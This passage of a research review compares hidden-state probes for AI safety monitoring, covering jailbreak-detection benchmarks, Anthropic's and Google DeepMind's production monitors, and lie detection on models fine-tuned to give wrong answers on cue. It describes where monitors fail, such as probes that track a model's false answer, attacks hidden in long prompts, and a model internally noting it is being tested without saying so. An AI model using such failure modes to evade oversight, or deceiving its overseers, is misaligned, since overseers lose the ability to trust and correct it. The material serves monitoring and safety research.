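| XSTest | 0.975 | 0.990 | 0.979 |
| WildJailbreak | 0.835 | 0.965 | 0.920 |
| DoNotAnswer | 0.880 | 0.933 | 0.868 |
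| Mean | 0.842 | 0.889 | 0.889 |

The single-layer probe and the all-layer linear probes score each layer the same way, so the difference in their results comes from the added layers. Adding layers helped on every benchmark, and most on WildJailbreak, which includes harmful requests disguised to get past a model's safety training. Part of that gain came from not relying on a single badly chosen layer. In Qwen3-1.7B, the probe on the layer that looked best on the other six benchmarks scored only 0.60 on WildJailbreak, while the all-layer probe scored 0.91.

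The difference-of-means probe is weaker evidence for reading many layers, because it also scores each layer differently. Its results show that reading more layers doesn't automatically help. When the same seven benchmarks supplied both training and test prompts, it reached only 0.911, compared with 0.941 for the best single layer and 0.954 for the all-layer linear probes.

All-layer linear probes also help less when false alarms must be very rare. With all seven benchmarks in training and a false-alarm rate of 5%, they caught 74.7% of unsafe prompts, while a probe on the best single layer caught 68.6%. On the three benchmarks that Sim and Park had marked in advance as hard (BeaverTails, ToxicChat and PKU-SafeRLHF), with a false-alarm rate of 1%, the all-layer probes caught 18.7% and the single-layer probe 20.0%.

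Geometry-Lite, Sim and Park's probe, helps explain where the gain comes from. At each layer, it measures how far a prompt lies on the safe or unsafe side in three ways: distance to the average safe and unsafe states, similarity to the nearest training examples, and the output of a linear probe. It then summarises how each measure changes with depth in 13 numbers, and a final classifier combines the resulting 39. Computing these numbers also requires the linear probes and the stored training examples, which aren't included in that count. Its mean AUROC on held-out benchmarks was 0.898.

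Sim and Park got the same 0.898 when they used only the summaries of position, such as the share of layers on the unsafe side. They got 0.795 when they used only the summaries of movement towards the unsafe side. So most of the benefit seems to come from many layers agreeing, as in the averaging example, and little of it from changes between layers, as in the subtraction example.

### When the last layer beats the "best" one

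Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *ForeSight*, tried to predict from the model's first generated token whether its whole answer would be harmful. They had three other language models judge the complete answers, and kept only those on which all three agreed.

ForeSight trains a linear probe on each layer, with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero. It keeps the coordinates with the largest weights, groups those that rise and fall together across the training examples, and averages each group. It then scales each layer's averages according to how well that layer's probe did on validation data, with the worst layer scaled to zero. A small neural network makes the prediction from the scaled averages.

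Wang and colleagues measured performance with F1, a score out of 100 that combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of harmful answers caught. ForeSight scored 73.1 on Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over five datasets, while a probe on the last layer scored 60.9 and a probe on the best single layer scored 59.9.

ForeSight also selects coordinates and uses a neural network, so the 12-point lead doesn't come only from reading more layers. On one dataset, HarmEval, it scored 73.5 with the full hidden states and 78.5 after selecting and grouping coordinates. That difference is a few test prompts at most, but it suggests that the selection helped.

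The single-layer results are evidence against ruling out the last layer, which scored one point higher than the "best" layer. Since the last layer was also a candidate for the best one, this could only happen if Wang and colleagues chose the "best" layer on other data and it wasn't the best on the test data. The gap is too small to show that the last layer is better. Each dataset had only 408 to 792 usable answers, most of which went into training, so one or two prompts could account for the difference. But if the last layer were generally a bad place for a probe, it should have scored clearly lower.

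The task may favour late layers, because the probe has to predict what the model will say, and the first few words often show whether it is refusing. Sim and Park's probes classified prompts instead, and there the result depended on the model family. These are the AUROCs on their three hard benchmarks, with all seven in training and three models per family:

| Family | Last layer | Best single layer | All layers, linear probes |
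|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.876 | 0.871 | 0.890 |
| Gemma | 0.856 | 0.881 | 0.891 |
| Qwen3 | 0.844 | 0.853 | 0.876 |

Avoiding the last layer would have helped clearly with Gemma, slightly with Qwen3 and not at all with Llama. Reading every layer gave the best result in all three families, and it didn't require knowing which kind of model was being monitored.

### What Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's monitors read

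Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic built a system to stop Claude from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its probe joins the states of all the layers and produces a score at every token, so the system can stop an answer partway through.

Scoring every token makes training harder, because each label covers a whole conversation. A harmful conversation may open with the same harmless words as an innocent one, and ordinary training would penalise the probe for calling those words harmless. Cunningham and colleagues average the score over 16 tokens, call the result z_t, and weight the training loss at each position by

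exp(z_t) / Σ_s exp(z_s)

If one position scores −4 and another 3, the second gets 99.9% of the weight. The harmless opening of a harmful conversation therefore hardly counts, but a high-scoring false alarm in an innocent conversation counts heavily.

The researchers chose to read all the layers because it worked best. They tested probes on about 7,000 conversations in which people had tried to get past Claude's safeguards, with the threshold set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary chats. About 1.4% of the attacks succeeded when the probe read all the layers, and every version that read fewer layers did worse. This is direct evidence for the view, though it comes from one model and one kind of harm.

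In the full system, the probe passes suspicious conversations to a second classifier, a fine-tuned version of Claude Haiku 4.5, and the system combines the two scores. Anthropic ran it on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic for a month starting in December 2025. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the second classifier, and the system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal. The system needed about a fortieth of the computation of an earlier design in which a language model checked every conversation. Attackers spent about 1,700 hours on it and found one serious weakness, but no method that got detailed answers to all eight test questions. These results depend on both classifiers, so they don't show how much the extra layers contributed.

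Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind instead take states from one layer, halfway through Gemini, and give no reason for that depth. They acknowledge that they didn't compare their probes with probes that read every layer. Using one layer kept the amount of data per token small, which made experiments easier. They trained each design from 100 random starting points, and an automated search tried about 2,500 designs.

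Most of their improvement came from combining tokens better. A linear probe that averaged over all the tokens missed 99% of attacks hidden in very long prompts. Their selected probe, which takes the highest score from any 10-token window, missed 3%. Choosing a different layer wouldn't fix the averaging, because a few harmful sentences barely change the mean of several hundred thousand tokens. The two companies' results don't show which layers are better, since one system monitors prompts for cyberattacks and the other monitors whole conversations for weapons information.

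### More weights, more labels and less insight

Both single-layer and all-layer probes can overfit. A linear probe with d weights and a constant can match any labels, even meaningless ones, on up to d + 1 examples, unless the examples line up in an unusual way. With 3,000 labelled prompts, the 4,096 weights of a single-layer probe are already enough to do this, as are the 131,072 weights of an all-layer probe. Both therefore need a penalty on large weights, and the all-layer probe needs it more. Standardising each layer separately stops the penalty from favouring the late layers just because their values are larger.

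A probe that reads many layers has more weights and so usually needs more labels. With few enough labels, a single-layer probe should still do better. The ForeSight results fit this. ForeSight led the next-best detector by 3.3 F1 points with all the pooled training data, but by only 0.6 with a quarter of it. Cunningham and colleagues, however, used only about a quarter of their training set because more examples didn't improve the probe. A large developer that can generate labelled conversations automatically probably has enough labels, but a small team with a few hundred examples of a rare behaviour may not.

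The objection about insight is harder to answer. Suppose two layers hold the same number x. The weights (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (100, −99) all give a score of x, so the weights can't be used to tell where the model computed the property. The last pair also magnifies small differences between the layers. If the second layer's copy is 0.1 larger on a new kind of prompt, the three scores change by 0, 0.05 and −9.9. A penalty on squared weights prevents this by selecting (0.5, 0.5), but those weights still don't show which layer matters.

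An auditor can learn more when each layer has its own probe, because they can see at what depth each score rises. They can also change the layers' states and check whether the model behaves differently. Wang and colleagues moved the states at the first generated token away from the directions their layer probes had learned, and the share of harmful answers fell from 79% to 70%. Using random directions instead lowered it to 74%, so about half of the drop may be unrelated to what the probes detect.

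### Monitors that turn hidden states into text

Another approach is to translate hidden states into words. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that Anthropic considers this kind of monitoring urgent because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which makes it riskier to rely on reading their output. Claude Mythos 5.2, for instance, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. Anthropic already bases some of its production monitors on tools that translate internal activity into text, but Lindsey doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

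One such tool, the Jacobian lens, reads intermediate layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a refined version, the J++ lens, that reduces noise. It sorts each layer's states into clusters, calculates a matrix for each cluster, and combines the matrices using learned weights that mostly discard the clusters with poor readings. The result is still one matrix per layer, so a monitor can apply the lens at many depths with moderate computation.

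A lens gives only a list of single tokens. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that produces whole descriptions by training two copies of the model together. One copy turns a hidden state into text, and the other reconstructs the state from that text alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, so the text has to carry information about the state. It doesn't directly reward text that is true or easy to understand, although the descriptions did become more informative during training. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases in which the model internally represented that it was being tested but its output didn't mention this.

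This method could show a reviewer what a probe has detected, and unlike a probe, it doesn't need labelled examples of the problem. But it takes far more compute. Describing a single hidden state in 100 tokens takes about 100 runs of a model as large as the one being monitored. Describing all 32 layers would take thousands of runs for each token the model writes, so a developer who uses this method still has to choose a layer.

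## Disputed point: do probes near the output lose information or only reliability on new data?

Developers who read only one layer usually hear that the last few are a bad choice, because probes do worse there. The property a probe is meant to detect may be harder to read in those layers, so the probe does badly even on data like its training examples. Or the property may be about as easy to read, but a probe trained there stops working when the data change. This matters because retraining can repair a probe that fails only on new data, but it can't restore missing information.

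*Readability*, R_l(B), is the score of a probe trained on layer l's activations for dataset B and tested on new examples from B. *Transfer*, T_l(A → B), is the score of a probe trained on the same layer's activations for dataset A and tested on B.

A probe trained on one dataset can fail on another even when the layer holds the information needed for both. Suppose a hidden state has two numbers, and a probe should tell a model's correct answers from its wrong ones. On trivia questions, correct answers have an average state of (1, 3) and wrong ones (−1, −3). On summaries, the averages are (1, −3) and (−1, 3). A probe that uses the difference between the trivia averages as its weights, (2, 6), gives correct trivia answers an average score of 20 and wrong ones −20. The same weights give correct summaries an average of −16 and wrong ones 16, so the probe tends to score wrong summaries higher.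 Retraining on summaries produces the weights (2, −6), which work there as well as the old ones did on trivia. A probe with weights (1, 0) would work on both datasets, but nothing in the trivia data favours it, because the second number separates those answers by more than the first.

### Reading truth from every layer of Qwen2.5

A fair comparison of layers needs labels that depend on more than vocabulary. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) tested a classifier that uses only which words and word pairs occur in a text. Its AUROC was between 0.70 and 1.00 on all 14 public safety datasets they tried. Almost any layer contains that word information, so a probe's success on such data is little evidence of how layers differ.

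They therefore built six datasets from *minimal pairs*, which are pairs of texts that differ only in the wording that determines their labels. In the truth dataset, one pair states truly that Bruce Darnell served in the United States Army and falsely that he served in the Marine Corps. Each false answer is true of somebody else, so the answer alone shouldn't reveal the label. In the sycophancy dataset, a user makes such a claim and the assistant agrees with it. The other four are labelled by whether a text violates a given policy clause, whether a request is harmful, whether a jailbreak template contains a harmful request, and whether data that an agent reads contains one. Each dataset has up to a million labelled examples for training and 36,000 for testing.

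Wu and Wei trained two kinds of probe on 20 base models (models with pretraining only) from five families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The single-layer probe is a logistic regression on the prompt's last token. The all-layer probe is the design that Cunningham and colleagues built for Claude, which reads every layer at every token. To find the best depth, they trained the single-layer probe on each layer of the seven Qwen2.5 models, using 100,000 labels from the truth dataset:

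| Qwen2.5 model | Best layer | Depth | AUROC lost by using the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 16 of 24 | 67% | 0.084 |
| 1.5B | 18 of 28 | 64% | 0.085 |
| 3B | 27 of 36 | 75% | 0.056 |
| 7B | 19 of 28 | 68% | 0.049 |
| 14B | 31 of 48 | 65% | 0.022 |
| 32B | 45 of 64 | 70% | 0.025 |
| 72B | 64 of 80 | 80% | 0.018 |

At every size, probes on the first layer did little better than guessing, and the error rose again after the best layer. The single-layer probe works on standardised states, so the scale of a few large coordinates can't easily explain that rise. The best layer was well past the middle in all seven cases, so choosing the middle layer would have missed it.

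The loss in the last column shrinks as models grow mostly because the whole task becomes easier. With a million labels, the single-layer probe's error (1 minus the AUROC) was about 0.26 on the smallest model and 0.06 on the largest. If the errors with 100,000 labels were close to these, using the last layer instead of the best one raised the error by roughly 30% in both models. The absolute loss is still small on the largest model, where a last-layer probe would have an AUROC of about 0.92.

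Part of the loss may come from a mild change of data rather than from reduced readability. Wu and Wei split the truth dataset by relation, so the test statements are about relations, such as who is married to whom, that don't occur in training. The table doesn't show how much of the loss is due to this change and how much to depth.

The token position the probe reads also matters. The prompt's last token is the part of the chat template just before the model's reply, and the final state there is used only to predict the reply's first word. As shown earlier, a linear probe on the normalised final state can use almost nothing beyond the next-token probabilities. So if these probes used that state, the probabilities for the reply's first word must differ between true and false statements, even though the prompt doesn't ask whether the statement is true.

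Other results also suggest that the loss of readability is modest. In Sim and Park's tests, the last layer did clearly worse than the best one in only one of three model families. Truth also stays readable in the last layer, even in models trained to give wrong answers (see the next section). The sweep in the table covers one task and one family of base models, so the best depth could differ for harmful requests or for a finished chatbot.

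### When reading all the layers starts to pay

The all-layer probe doesn't require choosing a layer, but it needs many more labels. On the truth task with Qwen2.5, it first beat the single-layer probe at 10,000 labels on the 14B, 32B and 72B models, and at about 32,000 on the four smaller ones. With only 32 labels, the single-layer probe led by as much as 0.28. With a million, the all-layer probe led by 0.08 on the smallest model, but by less than 0.005 on the two largest. So on a large model with plenty of labels, a probe that reads one token at one well-chosen layer does nearly as well as one that reads all tokens at all layers. Because the all-layer probe also reads more tokens, its lead on small models may not come from the extra layers.

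Wu and Wei sum up the effect of labels in a formula. For a model with N billion parameters and D labels, the all-layer probe's error on the truth task is roughly

E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) × B / (B + D√N)

where E(N) = 0.15 × N^(−0.22) is the lowest error that a model of that size allows, and B is 3,400 for Qwen2.5. The error starts at 0.5, which is guessing, and falls towards E(N) as labels accumulate. For the 7B model, which really has 7.6 billion parameters, the lowest error is 0.096, and 10,000 labels bring it down to 0.14. Doubling a model's size lowers the floor by 14%.

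A similar formula describes the single-layer probe. Using only models of up to 14B parameters, Wu and Wei predicted that the all-layer probe would overtake the single-layer one at 9,300 labels on the 32B model, and it did so at 9,100. The constants in these formulas differ between tasks and model families, so a developer would have to measure a few small models from the same family before making such a prediction.

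### Thirty-two text tasks and the compression argument

Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, compared layers on a much wider range of tasks, though none was monitoring. They used each layer's hidden states as summaries of a text and tested them on 32 classification, clustering and reranking tasks, with models that included Pythia, Llama 3, BERT and Mamba. In nearly every task, some earlier layer beat the last one, by 2% to 16% on average. Picking the best of dozens of layers after seeing the results inflates that layer's score a little. But scores averaged over all 32 tasks also tended to peak around mid-depth, which is unlikely to be due to chance.

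They explain the advantage by *compression*, which they measure with an entropy. Put the states of a prompt's tokens into a matrix Z with one row per token, and compute the eigenvalues of ZZᵀ. If p_i is eigenvalue i's share of their total, the entropy is

S = −Σ_i p_i log p_i

and e^S is roughly the number of directions that the states occupy. Four equal shares give e^S = 4. Shares of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give about 1.2, which means that the states lie almost on a line.

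In Pythia, this entropy drops in the middle layers and recovers towards the end, whereas in BERT, which sees the whole text at once, it stays fairly high. Skean and colleagues argue that the middle layers of a model like Pythia discard noise but keep what most tasks need, and that the last layer is too specialised to the model's training task. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia, a layer's entropy and several related measures were strongly associated with its scores on the tasks.

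The association is weak support, because any quantity that changes smoothly with depth will tend to track the scores. Massive activations could also explain the drop in entropy, since they too appear after a few early layers and disappear near the end. For example, a 100-token prompt in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 might have one value of 2,600 on the first token and values of about 0.2 in all other coordinates across the prompt. The square of the large value is 6.8 million, while the squares of all the others add up to about 16,000. One direction then accounts for more than 99% of the total, and the entropy falls almost to zero whatever the other 99 tokens contain. Skean and colleagues found the drop not in the separate outputs of the attention and feed-forward parts but in the residual stream, which is also where massive activations would cause it. The middle layers score better either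 way, but compression may not be the reason.

Lower scores also don't show that the last layer lacks the information. In *Improving LLM Final Representations with Inter-Layer Geometry*, Ulanovski, Blyachman and Bechler-Speicher (2026) tested several ways of reading Llama-3-8B on five text classification tasks. Average accuracy was 60% with the plain last-layer states and 65% with the best single layer. A small neural network trained on the last layer reached 84%, and a network that let all the layers exchange information reached 88%. The plain baseline follows Skean and colleagues' set-up, so differences in training may account for part of the jump from 60% to 84%. Even so, the last layer evidently still holds most of the information these tasks require, in a form that the simpler method missed.

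### A test on image models

If predicting the next word makes the last layer worse, models trained on a different task shouldn't show the effect. Skean and colleagues tested this on five image transformers. In four, accuracy rose until the last layer. Accuracy peaked in the middle only in AIM, which learns to predict an image patch by patch, much as a language model predicts text. They concluded that this kind of prediction causes the middle layers' advantage.

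Odonnat, Feofanov and colleagues (2026) dispute that conclusion in *Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, pointing out that the earlier test used ImageNet, which was part of the models' own training data. They took an 86-million-parameter image transformer trained on labelled ImageNet pictures without patch-by-patch prediction, and trained linear probes on each layer with 11 other datasets. Probes on the last layers did well on photographs of flowers. They did worse on CIFAR-10, a set of small everyday pictures, and worse still on versions of those pictures with altered contrast or added noise. When Odonnat and colleagues first fine-tuned the whole model on a dataset, its last layer became the best.

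Each of these probes was trained and tested on the same dataset, so the result concerns how well a probe can read information from a layer, not how reliable it is on new data. The datasets differed in how far their images were from the model's own training data. If language models behave the same way, a late-layer probe would have the most trouble with unusual text, such as the requests in code or cipher that attackers send, even after training on examples of it.

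This evidence calls for caution, though, because fine-tuning teaches the last layer to separate exactly the classes that the probe then looks for, so the probe should do best there. Odonnat and colleagues also ranked the datasets by how well the fine-tuned model did on them, which doesn't distinguish unfamiliar data from data that is simply hard. For example, noise destroys detail in a picture, so a model could find noisy pictures hard however many it had seen.

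They also found that a layer's output isn't always the best thing to probe. On pictures with speckle noise, the best probe on the activations inside a feed-forward part scored 63.4%, compared with 59.8% for the best one on layer outputs. On clean pictures, the best probe on layer outputs did better, scoring 92.1% compared with 85.3%. The feed-forward activations contain four times as many numbers as the layer's output, which may be why they help in one case and hurt in the other.

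### Five degrees of unfamiliar data

Testing transfer requires a different experiment, in which the probe is run on data unlike its training examples. Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) trained over 2,000 probes for this purpose in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*. The probes estimate how likely a model's answer is to be wrong, with labels from an automatic score of the answer's factual agreement with a reference answer. The main probe, SAPLMA, is a small neural network whose input is the hidden state averaged over the answer's tokens.

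They grade the probes by *prediction-rejection ratio*. Sort the answers by the probe's uncertainty, discard them one by one starting with the most uncertain, and record the average quality of the answers that remain. The ratio compares the area under this curve with the areas for a random order and a perfect one:

PRR = (area − random area) / (perfect area − random area)

The PRR is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for a random one. Suppose a probe ranks two right and two wrong answers, from most to least uncertain, as wrong, right, wrong, right. As we remove the most uncertain answers one at a time, the share of right answers among the rest goes from 0.50 to 0.67, 0.50 and then 1.00, an average of 0.67. A perfect ranking averages 0.79 and a random one 0.50, so the probe's PRR is 0.167 / 0.292, or 0.57. The same ranking has an AUROC of 0.75.

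The experiment, called ProbeDrift, keeps the number of training examples at 1,800 and makes them progressively less like the test data. These are the PRRs on three question-answering datasets with short answers, for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Training data | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|
| The same dataset | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Nine other datasets, covering questions and summaries | 0.46 | 0.26 |
| One other question-answering dataset | 0.26 | −0.12 |
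| Three summarisation datasets | 0.35 | −0.14 |
| One summarisation dataset | 0.32 | 0.18 |

The degrees of unfamiliarity are only a rough scale. The middle-layer probe did better after training on three summarisation datasets than on one dataset of questions, probably because variety helps and because the question dataset has much longer answers than the tests do. But the middle layer led in every row, and its smallest lead was on familiar data.

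Average scores for Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B allow a rough split between readability and transfer. They come from a smaller selection of datasets, including one with long answers. Middle-layer probes scored 0.58 on familiar data and 0.25 when trained only on other tasks, while last-layer probes scored 0.52 and −0.05. The gap between the layers therefore grew from 0.06 to 0.30, so about a fifth of the larger gap was already there on familiar data and the rest appeared when the data changed.

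That split is only approximate, because the scores come from single training runs and last-layer results vary a lot between runs. On SciQ, a set of science questions, a last-layer probe trained on other tasks scored −0.33 in the reported run but averaged −0.02 over five runs. The middle-layer figures were 0.35 and 0.29. The negative scores therefore probably reflect guessing rather than a reversed ranking, and the real gap between the layers is likely to be smaller than the largest reported gaps.

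A shortage of examples doesn't seem to explain the gap. With four times as many examples, the last-layer probe for Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.09 on unfamiliar tasks, compared with 0.32 for the middle-layer probe. Across six models, probes trained on other tasks averaged 0.20 at the middle layer and 0.05 at the last. The exception was Qwen-2.5-3B, where the exact middle did worse than the last layer and the best results came about eight layers after the middle, near layer 26 of 36. Wu and Wei found that layer 27 was best for truth in the base version of the same model. For Qwen models at least, choosing a layer before the last few seems safer than choosing one in the middle.

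Like the choice of layer, the choice of which tokens to read can matter mainly on new data. Stacey and colleagues kept to the middle layer but read only the answer's last token instead of the average over its tokens. The PRR barely changed on familiar data, from 0.58 to 0.57, but fell from 0.25 to 0.09 when the probe was trained on other tasks.

### Why a refitted probe still works

A probe that has failed on a new dataset usually recovers if it can learn from that dataset. Stacey and colleagues tested this with linear probes at layer 16 of Llama-3.1-8B. On trivia questions, the rank correlation between a probe's predictions and the quality of the answers was 0.54 after training on trivia and 0.27 after training on summaries. On PubmedQA, a set of medical questions with long answers, it was 0.35 after training on PubmedQA and −0.09 after training on summaries. The probes scored the same hidden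 states in both cases, so lost information can't explain the lower correlations. The direction that goes with a correct answer differs between datasets.

This analysis covered layer 16, in the middle of the model, but not the last layer. The last layer's 0.52 on familiar data shows that a probe there can also learn each dataset when it is trained on examples from that dataset.

These experiments don't establish why the useful direction changes more from task to task near the output. One plausible reason is that late states mostly represent upcoming words. In a trivia answer, a near-tie between two names is a good sign that the model lacks the fact, so a late-layer probe trained on trivia may learn to detect such near-ties. That wouldn't help with summaries, where a near-tie between "said" and "stated" doesn't indicate missing facts. Earlier layers may hold a more general trace of whether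 the model has the relevant facts, but that also needs testing.

### The simplest signal in the output

One result from the same experiments makes it hard to attribute the probes' poor results on new data to the end of the network itself. Stacey and colleagues compared the probes with *maximum sequence probability*, the probability the model gave its whole answer, calculated by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. This measure needs no training data, so it can't fail as a probe does when new data differ from the data it was trained on. On short answers it scored 0.57 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.64 for Gemma-2-9B. They tested 11 trained methods on both models under four kinds of shift, and only one of the 88 results was better, a score of 0.59 for Llama from a hybrid method that uses the output probability itself.

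The model computes this probability from its last-layer states, so those states do contain a signal that still works when the task changes. Why did the last-layer probes fail to detect it?

A linear probe can't express the probability of the model's chosen token, because the right weights depend on which token that is. In the toy model with the words "yes", "no" and "maybe", the state (2, 1) gives "yes" a probability of 0.72, and (−2, 1) gives "no" the same. Halfway between them, at (0, 1), the most likely word is "maybe", at only 0.58. A linear probe's score at the halfway point is always the average of its scores at the two ends, so it can't rate both confident states above the uncertain one. SAPLMA is a neural network and could do so in principle, but it would have to learn the comparison for a whole vocabulary from 1,800 examples. Averaging the states over the answer also blurs the individual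 probabilities before the network receives them.

Stacey and colleagues combined the two signals, weighting them equally on the most familiar examples. Their method uses only the output probability for any example further from the training data than half of the training examples are. For Llama on short answers, it scored 0.66 on familiar data, 0.61 after training on nine other datasets and 0.57 under the three larger shifts. It isn't ready for live monitoring because it ranks each answer against the rest of the test set.

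Output probability also has limited uses. On long answers it did no better than guessing, with scores of −0.01 and −0.10, perhaps because a correct summary can be worded in so many ways that any particular wording is unlikely. The middle-layer probe reached 0.32 on long answers from familiar data, but fell to between −0.05 and 0.12 on unfamiliar data. Output probability measures the model's uncertainty, but a model may be completely confident when it gives a deceptive answer or writes malware. The output has no ready-made signal for those properties, so a developer has to train a monitor to detect them.

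Retraining a probe for new data can take few labelled examples. On the truth task, Wu and Wei's single-layer probe got halfway from guessing to its best score with about 1,800 labels on the 0.5B model, 99 on the 7B model and 15 on the 72B model. But developers can't label a new kind of attack until somebody notices it. Until then, a monitor has to rely on transfer from familiar attacks, and a test on those familiar attacks would have shown little difference between the layers. A more realistic test leaves one kind of attack out of training at a time and compares the layers on that kind.

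## Disputed point: should a monitor follow what the model knows or what it will say?

For a lie detector, the most important change in the data is from honest answers to dishonest ones. If a developer trains a truth probe only on honest answers, the correct answer and the model's answer are the same in every example, so the probe can succeed by reading either. If it learns to read the model's answer, it will label the model's lies as true.

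*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) offers a working definition of "knowing" that accepts any of three kinds of evidence that a model believes a statement. The text in front of the model may clearly support the statement, the model may reliably say it once the pressure to say something else is gone, or the model may have done well on training data that it couldn't predict without the belief. None of these depends on what the model says in the case at hand, so a model can say something that contradicts what it knows.

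Whether a monitor should follow what the model knows or what it will say depends on the monitor's purpose. A lie detector has to follow what the model knows, to compare it with what the model says. A monitor that stops harmful answers before the model writes them has to follow what the model will say, because a model that knows how ransomware works but is about to refuse is not dangerous. ForeSight, which predicts harm from the first generated token, is a monitor of this second type. A monitor that screens prompts for hacking requests strictly needs neither, since it only has to recognise what the user wants.

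If the last layers mainly help predict the next word, a lie detector should read the middle layers and a predictor of harmful answers should read the last ones. Good evidence supports part of this.

### Models that give Bob wrong answers

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, trained models to give wrong answers on cue to questions they can answer correctly. These "quirky" models answer correctly when the prompt contains the name "Alice" and make systematic errors when it contains "Bob". The researchers wrote 12 datasets of two-choice questions and fine-tuned eight models on each dataset separately, making 96 quirky models. The eight models were six sizes of Pythia, from 410 million to 12 billion parameters, and the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Mistral.

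Bob's errors follow rules, so they look more like real misconceptions than random noise. In the addition dataset, Bob accepts a sum if its first digit is one too high, so he calls 12 + 25 = 47 true and 12 + 25 = 37 false. In other datasets, he takes the largest city in a region for its capital, or calls a review positive if it contains any of 2,000 positive words.

Mallen and colleagues trained linear probes on every layer using only Alice's prompts, then tested them on Bob's. Probes on the early layers picked up little signal. Those on the middle layers still tracked the correct answer even when the model gave Bob's wrong one. Probes on the later layers were less predictable, and some tracked the model's output.

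A likely reason is that a late state contains both answers. Suppose one number in the state records whether the sum is right, and another records whether the model is about to say "True". The two always agree on Alice's prompts, so the probe can fit the training data using either. If it relies on the second, it ranks Bob's sums the wrong way round. In a middle layer that doesn't yet contain the second number, the probe has to use the first.

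This led Mallen and colleagues to propose the *Earliest Informative Layer* rule. It uses the earliest layer l that satisfies

AUROC(l) − 0.5 ≥ 0.95 × (best AUROC − 0.5)

where each AUROC comes from new examples of the same kind as the training data. Suppose a developer probes seven layers of a 32-layer model and gets these results on Alice's prompts:

| Layer | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 | 24 | 28 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
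| AUROC | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.95 |

The best score is 0.97, which is 0.47 above guessing (0.5). Keeping 95% of that margin requires a score of at least 0.947. Layers 16 to 32 all qualify, and the rule picks layer 16, the earliest. Layer 24 has the highest score, 0.02 above layer 16 on honest examples, but a monitor there has a greater risk of following the lie.

The rule is useful because it needs no examples of lies. But Mallen and colleagues proposed it after seeing that middle layers generalised better in these same models, so their results may somewhat overstate how well it works.

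They report those results as the share of a gap that a probe recovers:

share = (AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The ceiling is the score of a last-layer probe trained on correct labels with Alice's prompts. The floor is the score of a last-layer probe trained to predict Bob's answers but graded against the correct ones. The best probe was a logistic regression on *contrast pairs*. Its input for each question is the state after the "true" answer and the state after the "false" one, joined into a single vector. When trained on Alice's prompts and tested on Bob's, it recovered 89% of the gap between floor and ceiling.

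In a harder test, the probes were trained on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested on the hardest quarter of Bob's. This is closer to what a developer would face with a very capable model, where people can check only the easy answers. The best probe scored 0.79, against a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87, so it recovered 75% of the gap (calculated from unrounded scores). Simpler probes that read only the end of the question recovered 60% to 69%.

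The best probe recovered 92% on the datasets about sentiment and the hemispheres of cities, but only 40% on science questions. For capitals and book authors, the models had barely learned Bob's errors, so the gap was too small to measure well.

The late probes were unreliable even though the last layer still contained the truth. When Mallen and colleagues trained a last-layer probe on Bob's prompts with the correct labels, it reached an AUROC of 0.862 on his hard questions, compared with 0.867 for the equivalent probe on Alice's. The truth was almost as readable when the model said something false as when it answered honestly. Most of what a linear probe can read in that layer is also in the next-token probabilities, so those probabilities must contain a trace of the truth too. The unreliable probes failed because their training examples were ambiguous, and a few labelled lies might have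 been enough to fix that.

Disagreement between layers can also be a warning sign. Mallen and colleagues combined the outputs of every layer's probe into one list per question, and measured how far each list was from the usual pattern on Alice's easy questions. With no examples of Bob, this distance separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of up to 0.95. The change of name, rather than the false answers, could explain some of that separation. But the AUROC was close to 1 on almost all the datasets where the model treated Alice and Bob very differently, and lower on the others, so the answers evidently matter too.

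Quirky models may be easier to catch than a model that really deceives. The main experiments changed the models only slightly, by adding small matrices to their weights (a method called LoRA). This may have left the original computation of the truth intact and altered only what happens afterwards. When Mallen and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights instead, the best probe's share on the hard test fell slightly, from 76% to 69%, averaged over all the models except the largest. But a model that learned to deceive over a long training run could differ much more.

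### False examples in the prompt

A model can also abandon a correct answer because of something in its prompt. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) gave 11 models prompts with up to 40 solved examples of a classification task, such as deciding whether a review is positive. In some prompts every label was wrong in a consistent way, for instance with "positive" and "negative" swapped. They applied the logit lens at each layer to see which answer the model favoured there.

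Accuracy rose at a similar rate through the early layers whether the examples were correct or false. It then kept rising with correct examples but fell with false ones. The split came at what Halawi and colleagues call the *critical layers*, which were nearly the same for every dataset in a given model. In the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, it came between layers 13 and 14 of 28. They call the fall with false examples *overthinking*, because the model does better if it stops early.

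To find the cause, they removed the late layers, or only the attention or feed-forward parts of those layers. These are the average accuracies over 14 datasets:

| Model | Correct examples, full model | False examples, full model | False, without late layers | False, without late attention | False, without late feed-forward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 65.5% | 37.4% | 47.7% | 47.6% | 38.0% |
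| GPT-2 XL | 54.2% | 42.0% | 44.6% | 46.1% | 42.9% |
| GPT-NeoX | 61.7% | 45.2% | 46.1% | 44.4% | 44.8% |

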